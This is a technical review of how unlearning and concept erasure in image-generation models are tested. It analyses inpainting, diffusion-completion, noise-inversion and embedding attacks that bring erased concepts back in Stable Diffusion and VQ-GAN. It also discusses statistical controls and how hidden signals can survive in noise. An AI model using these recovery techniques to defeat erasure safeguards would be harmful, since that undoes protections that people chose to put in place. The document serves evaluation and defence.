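The VQ-GAN samples from Li and colleagues include two kinds of fish, one forgotten and one retained. This is a better test than comparing a fish with a building, because general damage to fish pictures would have spoiled both completions. But it is only one pair, and Li and colleagues do not report how often the model separates similar classes correctly.

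They also do not explain how they chose their examples. If an unlearned model still completes 10% of the forget pictures, five pictures drawn at random would all show noise 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and an author who picks examples by hand can always find five that do. With a larger random sample, such as 300 completions, finding none that shows the forgotten class would mean the true rate is probably below 1%.

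*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) leaves less room for selecting which results to show. It tests prompted image generation on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that includes churches, and prints the results as grids. Each row is a removed class and each column is a requested class, so the diagonal shows what the model generates when asked for the class it was meant to forget. Omitting a failure would leave a visible gap. Three grids, made with different random seeds, give three pictures per combination. That is still few, since a failure that occurs one time in ten would be absent from all three pictures 73% of the time. A cropping study could print the same kind of grid with one column for each position of the hole.

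### The embedding plot

Li and colleagues also computed CLIP embeddings for 50 completions each from the retain set and the forget set, and for the matching real pictures, and plotted them with t-SNE. Feng and colleagues repeated this for their own method with the same number of pictures. Forget-set completions that overlapped their originals in these plots would have been evidence against forgetting. In both plots, the retain-set completions lay near the real pictures and most of the forget-set completions lay far from them.

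The t-SNE program first calculates how near every picture j is to every picture i, where d is the distance between their embeddings:

nearness of j to i = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ²) / sum over all other pictures k of exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σ²)

The program chooses σ separately for each picture i so that every picture has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. For each pair of pictures, the program averages the nearness of i to j and of j to i. It then places the pictures as points on a plane and calculates a second set of nearness values from 1 / (1 + distance²). It moves the points to make the two sets agree as closely as possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

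The procedure preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the formula above. Suppose a picture has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4, so one is twice as far away as the other. After adding 100, the squared distances are 101 and 104, and the further neighbour is only 1.5% further away, but the plot is the same. Bergam and colleagues used measurements from 2,638 cells to build an "impostor" dataset with far weaker clusters and an almost identical plot.

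A wide gap between forgotten completions and real pictures in such a plot may therefore reflect a small difference in the embeddings. t-SNE can also misplace outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that it cannot draw one point extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. The few forgotten completions that did not lie far from the real pictures could be failures of forgetting or errors in the plot.

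The plots still provide weak evidence of a real difference, because earlier theory shows that t-SNE separates groups that are well separated in the data. The plots cannot show that the difference is noise.

An experimenter could learn more from the embeddings by comparing them directly instead of plotting them. For each of the 50 forget pictures, a program would embed only the filled hole and rank the 50 real centres by similarity to it. By chance, the right centre would rank first for 2% of the pictures. A much higher rate would mean that the noise depends on the surrounding picture.

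### Second completion

The strongest published check uses the original model to look for content in the noise. Li and colleagues ran it on VQ-GAN in these steps:

1. The unlearned model fills a central hole of 8 × 8 patches.
2. A program keeps the filled square and deletes everything around it.
3. The original model generates new surroundings from the square.
4. The usual scores measure the quality of the result.

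For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the original model in the first step. The program deletes the real surroundings, so the surroundings cannot raise the scores as they can in an ordinary completion test. Anything church-like in the final picture must come from the filled square or from the original model's own additions.

| Model that filled the hole | Forget FID | Forget IS | Forget CLIP | Retain FID | Retain IS | Retain CLIP |
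|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.96 | 27.95 | 0.49 | 36.14 | 27.28 | 0.37 |
| Unlearned model | 156.68 | 7.67 | 0.28 | 36.74 | 26.62 | 0.37 |

When the original model worked from the unlearned model's squares, all three forget-set scores became much worse, while the retain-set scores hardly changed. If it had rebuilt good churches, forgetting would have failed. The scores are better evidence than the sample pictures because they rule out any remnant that the original model could recognise and extend in a substantial share of cases.

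Li and colleagues conclude that the noise is "not correlated" with the real forget pictures, but their test can't establish this because the table has no row for fresh noise. The original model might also reach a CLIP similarity of 0.28 when it starts from random static, or it might score lower. To find out, an experimenter could give the original model the squares it produces from cropped noise images, which contain no church. If the similarity was still 0.28, the original model would be getting nothing from the forgotten pictures, whereas a similarity of 0.20 would mean that some trace remains.

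A more basic limit is that second completion shows only that the original model cannot use the noise, which may still contain information about the picture. The original model learned to extend pictures, not to decode noise. If a program rearranged the pixels of a church photograph in a fixed, secret order, the result would look like static and the original model could not continue it, but anyone who knew the order could restore every pixel. VQ-GAN also converts its input into codebook entries, so a signal too faint to change any entry never reaches the rest of the model.

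Li and colleagues report the test only for VQ-GAN. A leak is more plausible in the diffusion model, because its training target for forget pictures still depends on the visible region.

### A picture hidden in a faint signal

Image models can hide pictures in signals that people overlook. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a model in which one network turned aerial photographs into maps and another turned the maps back into photographs. Training penalised any difference between the original photograph and the rebuilt one.

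The rebuilt photographs contained details that the map did not appear to show. One reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof exactly, although the map showed that area as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the map, a fine texture appeared in regions that had looked empty. Adding noise to the map with a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and JPEG compression of the map destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which varies only slowly across the picture, had little effect. Most of the hidden information therefore lay in faint, pixel-level detail.

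CycleGAN learned to hide information because its training rewarded accurate reconstruction. Noise encoding has no such reward and pushes the encodings of all forget pictures towards those of noise, so a hidden copy as detailed as CycleGAN's is unlikely. But training for VQ-GAN and the MAE ends after five passes through the data, and any remaining differences between the encodings can affect the output.

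The second network in CycleGAN could read the hidden signal because the two networks were trained together. The original model in second completion had no such training, so it could miss this kind of signal.

### Pixel statistics

Simple statistics can find structure that neither a viewer nor the original model would notice. One is the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which a program can estimate as:

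correlation ≈ 1 − (mean squared difference between neighbours) / (2 × variance)

The table shows this applied to two invented rows of eight pixels. The first runs from a dark wall to a brighter sky. The second has the same values in shuffled order and represents noise.

| Row | Brightness values | Variance | Mean squared difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 10, 12, 14, 16, 30, 32, 34, 36 | 105 | 31.4 | 0.85 |
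| Noise | 14, 10, 32, 36, 12, 16, 34, 30 | 105 | 206.9 | 0.01 |

The mean and the variance are identical, so only the order of the pixels separates the two rows.

Another statistic, spectral flatness, uses the frequency spectrum, which gives the strength of broad, slow changes in brightness and of fine, rapid ones. Flatness is the geometric mean of the power at all frequencies divided by the ordinary mean. Suppose a program measures four frequencies, each double the last. White noise has equal power at all of them on average, for example 25, 25, 25 and 25, so its flatness is 1. In photographs, power typically falls steeply as frequency rises, for example 64, 16, 4 and 1. These values have a geometric mean of 8 and an ordinary mean of 21.25, so the flatness is 0.38. The program should average the spectra of many patches before calculating flatness, because random variation lowers the flatness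 of a single noise patch to about 0.56.

No unlearning paper appears to report either statistic for its noise-filled holes. Li and colleagues examined the pixel covariances of real picture collections when choosing their noise, but not those of their models' outputs.

Measurements from research outside unlearning suggest how well the correlation test might work. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) reports the average of the 20 strongest correlations within 8 × 8 blocks of pixels, or of latent entries for latent models. This average was about 0.04 for Gaussian noise and between 0.64 and 0.96 for pictures from seven diffusion models.

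They also ran the models backwards, which turns a finished picture into a noise-like pattern from which the model can approximately regenerate the picture. These patterns had average correlations between 0.045 and 0.50. The lowest value came from a latent diffusion model trained on faces, for which true noise scored 0.039, so a pattern that encodes a face is nearly indistinguishable from noise by this statistic.

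The same patterns also show up in the standard deviation of the values, which was 0.45 where the picture was plain and 0.59 elsewhere, compared with 1 for real noise. Staniszewski and colleagues found this loss of variation in all seven models, and it was usually greater in plain areas such as sky. An experimenter should therefore measure the standard deviation in each region, as well as the correlation.

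A model can fail this test even if it has forgotten the pictures, because the decoder may not reproduce pure white noise. The output would be evidence of the forgotten pictures only if it differed from what the original model produces when it completes cropped noise images.

An experimenter can also average away the noise in a diffusion model's outputs. They run the same cropped picture of a church through the unlearned model 400 times with different random numbers, then average the 400 filled holes. Independent noise shrinks to one twentieth of its strength, while anything common to all the runs stays. A faint steeple at a tenth of the noise level would be invisible in one output but twice as strong as the noise in the average. If the average shows a church, the model has kept part of what it was meant to forget.

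### A trained decoder

Each of these statistics measures a kind of structure that the experimenter chose in advance. A more general test would be to train a new network to find whatever distinguishes the noise patches. No paper on completion models appears to report such a test.

For the 100 forgotten ImageNet classes, the experimenter would cut the filled holes out of many pictures of each class and train a classifier to predict the class from the noise alone. Guessing would be right 1% of the time and, on 5,000 new patches, would rarely score above about 1.3%, so even an accuracy of 2% would show that the noise depends on the class.

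The result needs three comparisons. The same classifier should succeed on the original model's completions; otherwise it is too weak. Its accuracy should fall to 1% after training on shuffled class labels. Finally, because the noise might only repeat information about the visible region, a second classifier would receive that region without the noise, and a third would receive both. If adding the noise improves accuracy, the noise probably contains knowledge from the model's weights that the classifier did not learn from its own training pictures.

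A decoder trained to reconstruct pictures would test whether the diffusion model has stored particular photographs. The test should use pictures from the diffusion model's original training data, because the weights cannot have stored the hidden middle of a photograph the model was not trained on. One decoder would receive the visible region and the noise, and a second would receive only the visible region. If the first reconstructs the true middle better in photographs held back from the decoders' training, the diffusion model has kept details of those photographs.

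The experimenter must save the noise without compression. JPEG compression destroyed the hidden signal in CycleGAN's maps, and it could also make a model that still carries the forgotten picture appear to have erased it.

If the network succeeded, that would be strong evidence that the noise still carries the forgotten picture, but failure would rule out only what that network could learn from that number of examples. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) gives an example from language models. Its classifiers distinguished the responses of models unlearned with one method, NPO, from those of the original models with near-perfect accuracy. For another method, RMU, a spectral analysis of the final layer found no shift, but a nonlinear projection of the same layer separated the original model from the unlearned one more clearly. These classifiers detect only that unlearning took place, so a test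 for forgotten content needs labels that describe the content.

The audit by Varshney and Torra, which plants a distinctive mark in the forget pictures before unlearning, would supply such labels. A viewer checking the output for the mark could miss it beneath static. A classifier could instead learn to tell the filled holes of marked pictures from those of unmarked ones, provided that the visible regions do not reveal which pictures were marked. If it were reliably right more than half the time, the rate expected from guessing, that would show that a known part of the forget data had survived in the noise.

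## Giving erased text-to-image models part of a picture

Lu and colleagues tested whether part of a picture brings back a concept that an erased text-to-image model no longer produces from the prompt alone. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol and ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and golf balls. In their inpainting test, the erased model fills a hole in a finished picture. In their diffusion completion test, it finishes a picture that the original model began generating. Diffusion completion gives better evidence, although the inpainting test produced more dramatic numbers.

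### Filling a hole in the middle

The original model first generated pictures of each concept. Lu and colleagues then masked the central 225 × 225 pixels, about 19% of the picture, and had each erased model fill them in. They used a ready-made inpainting program, which takes a mask and a text prompt, according to the *Diffusers documentation*, Hugging Face's manual for its widely used software library. They don't give the prompt for this test, but their project page says that concepts came back with "the original prompt", so it was probably the plain request used elsewhere, such as "a picture of a garbage truck".

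An ordinary text-to-image model can fill a hole in a picture without retraining. At every denoising step, the program replaces the area outside the hole with the real picture, with noise added to match that step, and keeps the model's output inside the hole. The denoiser processes both areas together and fits the filling to its surroundings. Inpainting versions of Stable Diffusion instead receive the mask and the visible picture as extra inputs.

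In their appendix, Lu and colleagues do not make clear which design they used. They describe an inpainting program based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but their erased models came from version 1.4, and they do not explain how they combined the two. If they used any unedited weights from version 1.5, those weights could have supplied the erased concept.

The table compares prompting alone with inpainting. Accuracy is the share of pictures for which a classifier's top label was the erased object. The CLIP column gives the similarity between the filled square and the concept's name, multiplied by 100.

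| Model | Accuracy, prompt alone | Accuracy, inpainting | CLIP inside the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0% | 77.7% | 29.5 |
| UCE | 4.4% | 69.1% | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 69.1% | 26.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 68.5% | 23.9 |
| RECE | 4.0% | 68.2% | 26.3 |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 66.8% | 25.9 |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 63.8% | 22.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 61.7% | 24.8 |

The 78.0% comes from the completion test, in which the original model finishes its own pictures, so it amounts to ordinary generation.

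The classifier judged the whole picture, but the erased model had painted only a fifth of it, so the accuracy figures don't by themselves show that every method fails when the model is given part of a picture. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), which studies whether erasure can be reversed, still treats the results as failures, listing inpainting among the ways in which Lu and colleagues "demonstrated circumvention".

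### What the surroundings contribute

The other four fifths came from the original model's picture of the concept. A parachute or a garbage truck often extends well beyond a central square, so a classifier may recognise it from the part outside the square.

The control for this is simple: the experimenter gives the classifier the same pictures with the hole left blank. The erased model deserves credit only for what it adds to that score, measured against what the original model adds:

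share restored = (accuracy with erased model's filling − accuracy with blank hole) / (accuracy with original model's filling − accuracy with blank hole)

The answer depends heavily on the blank-hole accuracy, as three invented values show.

| Accuracy with blank hole (invented) | Share restored, UCE | Share restored, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 72% |
| 40% | 77% | 58% |
| 60% | 51% | 10% |

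Lu and colleagues report no such control in their preprint. They calculated CLIP similarity only inside the hole to avoid inflated scores, but they measured accuracy on the whole picture.

Their description of the results suggests that the last row is closest to the truth. They write that STEREO and gradient ascent produce "little to no meaningful inpainting", yet the classifier recognised the object in 63.8% and 61.7% of those pictures, respectively. A hole without meaningful content therefore seems to leave accuracy at around 60%. This is only a rough substitute for a blank hole, since a badly filled square may distract a classifier either more or less than an empty one would.

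The two scores also rank the methods differently. ESD-u and UCE have almost the same accuracy, at 68.5% and 69.1%, but ESD-u's fillings match the concept much less closely by CLIP score, at 23.9 against 26.9. Gradient ascent has a higher CLIP score than ESD-u but a lower accuracy. If the filled square had determined the classifier's answer, the two scores should agree more closely.

The choice of classifier may have made the surroundings count for even more. The main text mentions an ImageNet classifier, but the appendix describes one trained on Imagenette. With only ten labels, all very different, the visible edge of a church only has to look more like a church than like a golf ball or a French horn. (The description cannot be quite right, because Imagenette has no airliners, one of the ten erased objects.)

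The CLIP scores inside the hole avoid most of this trouble, but they need a reference point. When Lu and colleagues prompted the gradient-ascent models for the erased concepts with text alone, the pictures scored 24.3, although the classifier found the object in only 0.6% of them. A score of about 24 is therefore possible even when the object is almost always absent. The fillings from STEREO, ESD-u and gradient ascent scored between 22.7 and 24.8, which gives little sign that the concept returned. UCE, ESD-x and RECE scored between 26.3 and 26.9, roughly halfway between the reference point and the 29.5 of the original model's fillings, and the task-vector method scored just below them. Scoring a small square instead of a whole picture probably matters little, because the original model's fillings scored nearly as high as its whole pictures (30.2). The scores vary widely around these averages,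 with standard deviations of two to three points.

The sample pictures suggest that erased content partly returns. After the task-vector method had erased Van Gogh's style, the model still filled a hole in *The Starry Night* recognisably, even though the method had withstood searches for adversarial prompts. Style is hard to test this way, however, because the visible sky already shows the colours and swirling brushwork, and a model can continue both without having kept anything about Van Gogh.

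### Letting the original model begin the picture

In the diffusion completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps. The erased model then receives the unfinished picture and runs the remaining steps. No finished pixels pass from one model to the other, so the classifier cannot just recognise an untouched part of the input.

The unfinished picture is mostly noise. With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the clean picture has about 7% of its full strength at the start of a run, about 13% after 5 steps and about 20% after 10. A viewer would see static in all three cases. The denoiser sees more, and a program can show what it sees by subtracting the estimated noise:

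estimated clean picture = (noisy picture − √(1 − a) × estimated noise) / √a

Early in a run, this estimate is typically a blurred picture with the main shapes and colours in place but little detail. So after 5 steps, the original model has largely set where a dark upright shape will stand against a bright sky. The erased model then determines whether that shape becomes a steeple, a tree or a chimney.

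The table shows how often the classifier recognised the erased object in the finished picture. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy for concepts that Lu and colleagues had not erased, in pictures generated from prompts alone.

| Model | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps | Concepts not erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0% | 78.0% | – |
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
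| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

Inpainting accuracy varied by only 7 points between the methods, but in this test the gap between UCE and gradient ascent is 42 points after 5 steps and 59 after 10. After gradient ascent, the model finished the erased object in 1.1% of the pictures that the original model had begun, so what it painted probably contributed little to its 61.7% inpainting accuracy.

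The low scores also show that the first 5 steps do not determine what the final picture will contain, because otherwise every model that can still remove noise would finish the object. Most of the difference between UCE and gradient ascent must come from the remaining 45 steps, which the erased models ran themselves. UCE's 42.7% is therefore good evidence that the model can still draw the erased objects, since the picture it started from did not yet have the surface detail that turns a vague shape into a cassette player or a chainsaw.

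The strength of this evidence depends on the object. A model that retains nothing about churches might still use what it learned from other buildings to turn the outline of a church into an image that a classifier labels as a church, but it could hardly do the same for a French horn. Results for each object would help, but the published figures are averages.

Handing over after 10 steps instead of 5 makes the erased object appear much more often for some methods and only slightly more often for others. STEREO completes the object in 3.2% of cases after 5 steps and in 21.2% after 10, when the layout is clearer. Lu and colleagues call this surprising, because STEREO resists adversarial prompts better than most of the other methods. ESD-u gains only 4.4 points, although its 5-step rate is ten times STEREO's. A test at one handover point would have missed this difference. Handovers after 15 or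 20 steps would presumably raise the rates further, until the picture was already settled when the erased model took over.

If UCE only makes the concept's name work like an empty prompt, the UCE model should finish a picture exactly as the original model would with no prompt. Running the original model without a prompt and comparing the result with UCE's 42.7% would test this. A close match would mean that UCE had disconnected the word and left the rest of the model unchanged.

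The other run would give the gradient ascent models unfinished pictures of objects they should have kept. This would check whether their 1.1% partly reflects having become bad at finishing any picture begun by another model. General damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same models produced a recognisable picture for 52.2% of prompts about other concepts.

Diffusion completion shows what a model has kept, but it poses little practical threat. It requires the original model, and anyone who has that can use it to generate a church directly.

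### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

The distinction that Lu and colleagues draw between avoidance and destruction follows from a standard rule of probability:

P(picture given prompt) = P(picture) × P(prompt given picture) / P(prompt)

P(picture) is how likely the model is to produce a picture without a prompt, and P(prompt given picture) is how well the prompt fits the picture. A method that works by avoidance changes the fit, so the word "church" no longer leads to pictures of churches, but the model is as likely as before to produce them without a prompt. A method that works by destruction makes the model unlikely to produce pictures of churches with or without the word.

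A visible region acts like a second prompt, and it reaches the model through the pixels. Suppose that one unprompted picture in 1,000 is a church. Suppose also that a visible piece of steeple would fit half of all church pictures and one in 10,000 of the others. By the same rule, the finished picture should be a church about 83% of the time:

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.83

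Avoidance leaves this calculation unchanged. Destruction that makes churches a hundred times rarer lowers the result to about 5%. But if more of the building is visible, so that only one other picture in 10 million fits, the result rises to 98%. A large enough visible region can therefore overcome even destruction, unless destruction reduces the probability of the concept almost to zero. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we learn less about the model from a test with 81% of the picture visible than from one with a few visible clues.

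Lu and colleagues classify UCE and both versions of ESD as avoidance, and gradient ascent as destruction. The task-vector method fits neither type well. It nearly always fails to finish a partly generated picture, as expected from destruction, but it fills in missing regions about as well as the avoidance methods do. STEREO looks like destruction only when the original model has run fewer than 10 steps.

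Other tests supplied no part of a picture. In one, a program added extra noise after every denoising step, so that the model explored a wider range of possible pictures before producing the final one. The classifier found the erased object in 30.7% of pictures after ESD-x, 27.7% after ESD-u and 21.9% after UCE, but in only 2.7% after gradient ascent and 1.1% after STEREO. These figures are inflated because the program made 24 versions of each picture and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of showing the object, a set of 24 would include it at least once about 21% of the time.

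In this test, when Lu and colleagues ran UCE with an ordinary sampler that adds a standard amount of random noise, accuracy was already 18.3%, compared with 4.4% in the plain prompting test. Whether an erasure appears successful can therefore depend on a setting that users change freely, even without a supplied picture or an unusual prompt. Searches for adversarial prompts also bring erased concepts back, most often with methods that rely on avoidance.

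Another test tracked what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure becomes stronger. With gradient ascent and the task-vector method, the pictures moved steadily towards one consistent substitute, while with ESD they became varied, like pictures made without a prompt. The theory predicts both results. After destruction, the prompt still steers the model towards churches, so it draws the nearest thing it still can. After avoidance, the prompt doesn't steer it towards anything in particular. Lu and colleagues note that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, so the pattern alone does not prove which mechanism is responsible.

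The conference version adds a test in which a small classifier, trained to detect the concept in unfinished pictures, steers the erased model towards it. Lu and colleagues report on their project page that this test uncovered traces of the concept even in models that had withstood other tests. The results are harder to interpret than those from diffusion completion because the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so some of the traces may come from the classifier.

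They conclude overall that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept rather than removing it. The completion results support this well for UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u and RECE. The inpainting accuracies add almost no evidence.

Lu and colleagues report that the methods that best resist recovery tend to damage pictures of unrelated concepts. For each erased concept, they had the model generate ten pictures of each of the other twelve. Ranking the seven methods by accuracy on these pictures gives almost exactly the reverse of ranking them by resistance to completion.

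That does not prove that the damage to other concepts is unavoidable, because Lu and colleagues ran most methods at a single strength. They trained with gradient ascent for 60 steps on most concepts but for only 10 on spaniels and garbage trucks, to limit the damage. Fewer steps would presumably have spared other concepts but left more of the target. A fair comparison would vary the strength of each method and plot recovery against damage.

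### Recovery through context, and the limits on avoiding it

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that some of the trade-off is unavoidable. They study how the context in a text prompt can bring back an erased concept. For example, a model with "horse" erased may still draw a horse when a user asks for "a jockey at the racetrack".

Thirteen methods were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five targets: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. With STEREO, the target returned in only 3.5% of cases with indirect prompts, but the method also suppressed related concepts, such as donkeys when the target was a horse, and scored only 18.0 for preserving them. SEOT, which changes the numerical form of the prompt rather than the model's weights, scored 85.1 on related concepts but let the target return in 24.5% of cases. None of the thirteen methods did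 well on both measures.

Wang and colleagues explain this by overlap inside the model. They record the activity of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network for many prompts, and treat the results for each concept as a region in space. The overlap of a target concept is then:

κ = volume that the target's region shares with other concepts / volume of the target's region

The overlap κ is estimated by counting how many of the target's points lie close to a point from a related concept. The estimate is 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. STEREO did the most damage where the overlap was highest and the least where it was lowest, with preservation scores of 1.8 for dogs and 32.0 for castles.

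They also derive a lower limit on the damage:

γ ≥ κ × (1 − ε) / L

Here, γ is the average change in the layer's activity for prompts about other concepts, ε is the highest allowed probability that any prompt still produces the target, and L limits how fast that probability can change as the activity changes. To stop a prompt from producing a horse, the method must shift the layer's activity by at least a certain distance. Some prompts for donkeys cause almost the same activity, so their activity shifts too. With equal values of ε and L, the minimum damage for horses would be three times that for castles.

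The limit depends heavily on Wang and colleagues' assumption that successful erasure shifts every prompt whose activity falls in the target's region, including prompts for other things. A method that distinguished horses from donkeys using a signal outside this one layer might erase horses without affecting donkeys. The derivation also needs to establish how many prompts for other concepts fall in the shared part, because κ describes a share of the target's region, not of those prompts.

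Some of what Wang and colleagues count as damage is successful forgetting. The related concepts for dogs include puppies and labradors, and those for horses include mares and foals. Mares alone account for 0.78 of the 0.81 overlap for horses. A mare is a horse, so a model that has forgotten horses should not be able to draw one. STEREO also visibly degraded donkeys and zebras when it erased horses, which supports Wang and colleagues' argument better than the averages over all related concepts do.

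Their indirect prompts suggest a better inpainting test. Lu and colleagues always masked a central square, whatever it contained, so parts of the erased object often stayed visible. An experimenter could instead mask the whole horse with a rectangle and leave the racetrack and the jockey's head and shoulders visible. The surroundings would then contain no horse, so any horse in the finished picture would have to come from the model. The blank-hole control would still be worth running, because classifiers learn from photographs in which jockeys usually sit on horses, and so may report a horse that is not there.

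## Reconstructing pictures from an erased model and examining its internals

Stable Diffusion can generate a picture without adding randomness after the starting noise, so the prompt, the weights and that noise determine the whole picture. Staniszewski and colleagues used inversion, which runs the generation steps backwards from an existing photograph to find a starting noise from which the model can regenerate it. If a model can regenerate a photograph of a church this way after churches have been erased, it may still contain knowledge of churches. But the starting noise could also hold the information about the church, in which case the result is little evidence of what the model contains.

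### How closely erased models reproduce pictures

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, inverted pictures with models from nine erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and SalUn, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured how closely each regenerated picture matched the real one with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / typical pixel error)

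Pixel values run from 0 to 255. At 25 dB, which Rusanovsky and colleagues treat as high quality, the typical pixel error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 14 levels. At 31 dB, it is about 7.

They also measured how likely the model would be to draw that starting noise at random. For the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's latent, the negative log-likelihood is:

score = 15,056 + ½ × (sum of the squares of all the numbers)

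Random noise scores about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured the distance between the scores for pictures of the erased concept and those for random noise. They then divided it by the corresponding distance for unrelated photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A model that had forgotten churches should need a very unusual starting noise to produce one, so this relative distance should be well above 1. In their invented example of good forgetting, the relative distance is 43.

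| Concept | PSNR, original model | PSNR, erased models | Relative distance, original model | Relative distance, erased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.71 | 28.71–28.76 | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.33–32.50 | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Tench (a fish) | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |
| Garbage truck | 28.97 | 28.93–29.01 | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 |
| Van Gogh's style | 27.61 | 27.27–27.61 | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |

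Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the methods did not truly erase the concepts. The erased models reproduce the pictures as well as the original model does, but the match is suspiciously exact. For tench, all seven erased models have the same PSNR as the original to two decimal places. Most of the reconstruction error probably comes from the encoder and decoder that convert between pixels and latents, which the erasure methods do not change. If so, PSNR hardly depends on the part of the model that the methods changed.

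### What the starting noise can carry

A broken denoiser that always estimates zero noise would reproduce any picture with a high PSNR, even if it had learned nothing about churches or anything else. Running the steps backwards would only scale down the latent's values by a known factor each time, and running them forwards would scale them back up.

The likelihood score would reveal the broken denoiser, because a faint copy of a picture scores about 15,100 instead of 23,250. The relative distance would not reveal it, because unrelated photographs would lie equally far from random noise. The ratio would therefore be about 1, which Rusanovsky and colleagues would interpret as a failure to forget.

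The score also depends only on the size of the numbers, not their arrangement, so starting noise that contained the outline of a steeple could score exactly like random noise. Staniszewski and colleagues did find such structure, as correlations between nearby values. Measuring those correlations in the starting noise for churches would test more directly whether it contains the picture.

The starting noises are not especially likely either. The printed distances appear to be squared. If so, churches in the original model typically score about 640 points away from random noise, or seven standard deviations, and everyday photographs about 450 points. A model drawing noise at random would practically never start from the noise for either kind of picture.

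The comparison with everyday photographs still helps separate effects on the erased concept from general damage to the model. If an erasure made the model worse at handling every picture, both distances would grow and the ratio would change little. But the comparison cannot show that reproducing a church requires knowledge of churches, since knowledge of walls, edges and sky might be enough.

As a harder test, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result with a model from which churches had been erased. The PSNR was 15 dB, compared with 26.3 dB for the unshuffled picture, and the starting noise was less likely (a score of 23,890 against 23,050). Inversion therefore reproduces some pictures better than others, and what the model learned in training about how pictures usually look seems to help. However, this was a single picture,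 and shuffling destroys ordinary edges and surfaces as well as the church.

A better control would be a model trained without any church pictures. If it also reproduced them at about 28.7 dB from similarly likely noise, the test would not be measuring knowledge of churches. Rusanovsky and colleagues did not include such a model.

For each of five pictures per concept, they also began from ten unrelated photographs and found many different starting noises that reproduce the same picture. They argue that erasing a concept completely may be intractable because every one of these noises would have to stop working. The original model also gives similar results, with a PSNR of 22.96 for churches against 22.92 to 23.51 in the erased models. The variety of starting noises is therefore a general property of Stable Diffusion and adds little evidence about what erasure left behind.

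### Objects that return without a prompt

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) checked whether an erased object appeared in the output, not whether a particular photograph was reproduced. They erased ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, horses and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler. For each kind, they used 150 pictures made by the original model. The concept reproduction rate is the share of outputs in which an object detector found the erased object.

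The starting noise was computed with either the erased model or the original model. Tests also covered learned embeddings, which act as invented words that a program fits to example pictures.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Noise from the erased model, no prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Noise from the original model, no prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
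| Noise from the original model, object named | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |
| Embedding fitted to the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding fitted to the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |

The rates above 90% for noise from the erased model are the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The same model turns the picture into noise and back, so even a badly altered denoiser can undo its own changes, as the broken denoiser did.

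Noise from the original model avoids this problem. The object returns only if the erased model removes noise roughly as the original would. After UCE, it returned in 95.2% of pictures, which suggests that UCE changes the model very little when there is no prompt. The lower rate for ESD, 57.3%, shows that its training also changed how the denoiser behaves without a prompt. Naming the object in the prompt reduces all three rates, which makes sense if the erasure works partly through the word.

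Even these rates do not directly measure what a model retains. When Weng and colleagues computed the noise with Stable Diffusion 1.5, ESD's rate rose from 57.3% to 89.9%. The erased model was the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the noise. The researchers did not run a control test with objects that the model had never learned.

The results show that a model's resistance to adversarial prompts is a poor predictor of its resistance to pictures. Receler, which includes training against adversarial prompts, produced the erased object in 14.8% of cases when Weng and colleagues used such prompts, but in 79.0% when it received noise from the original model.

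### Adding noise where the object would appear

Weng and colleagues propose a remedy called IRECE, which works during generation. Early in the run, when the clean picture has about a fifth of its full strength, IRECE uses cross-attention to find the region related to the erased object's name. It replaces the latent there with fresh random noise, and the erased model completes the picture.

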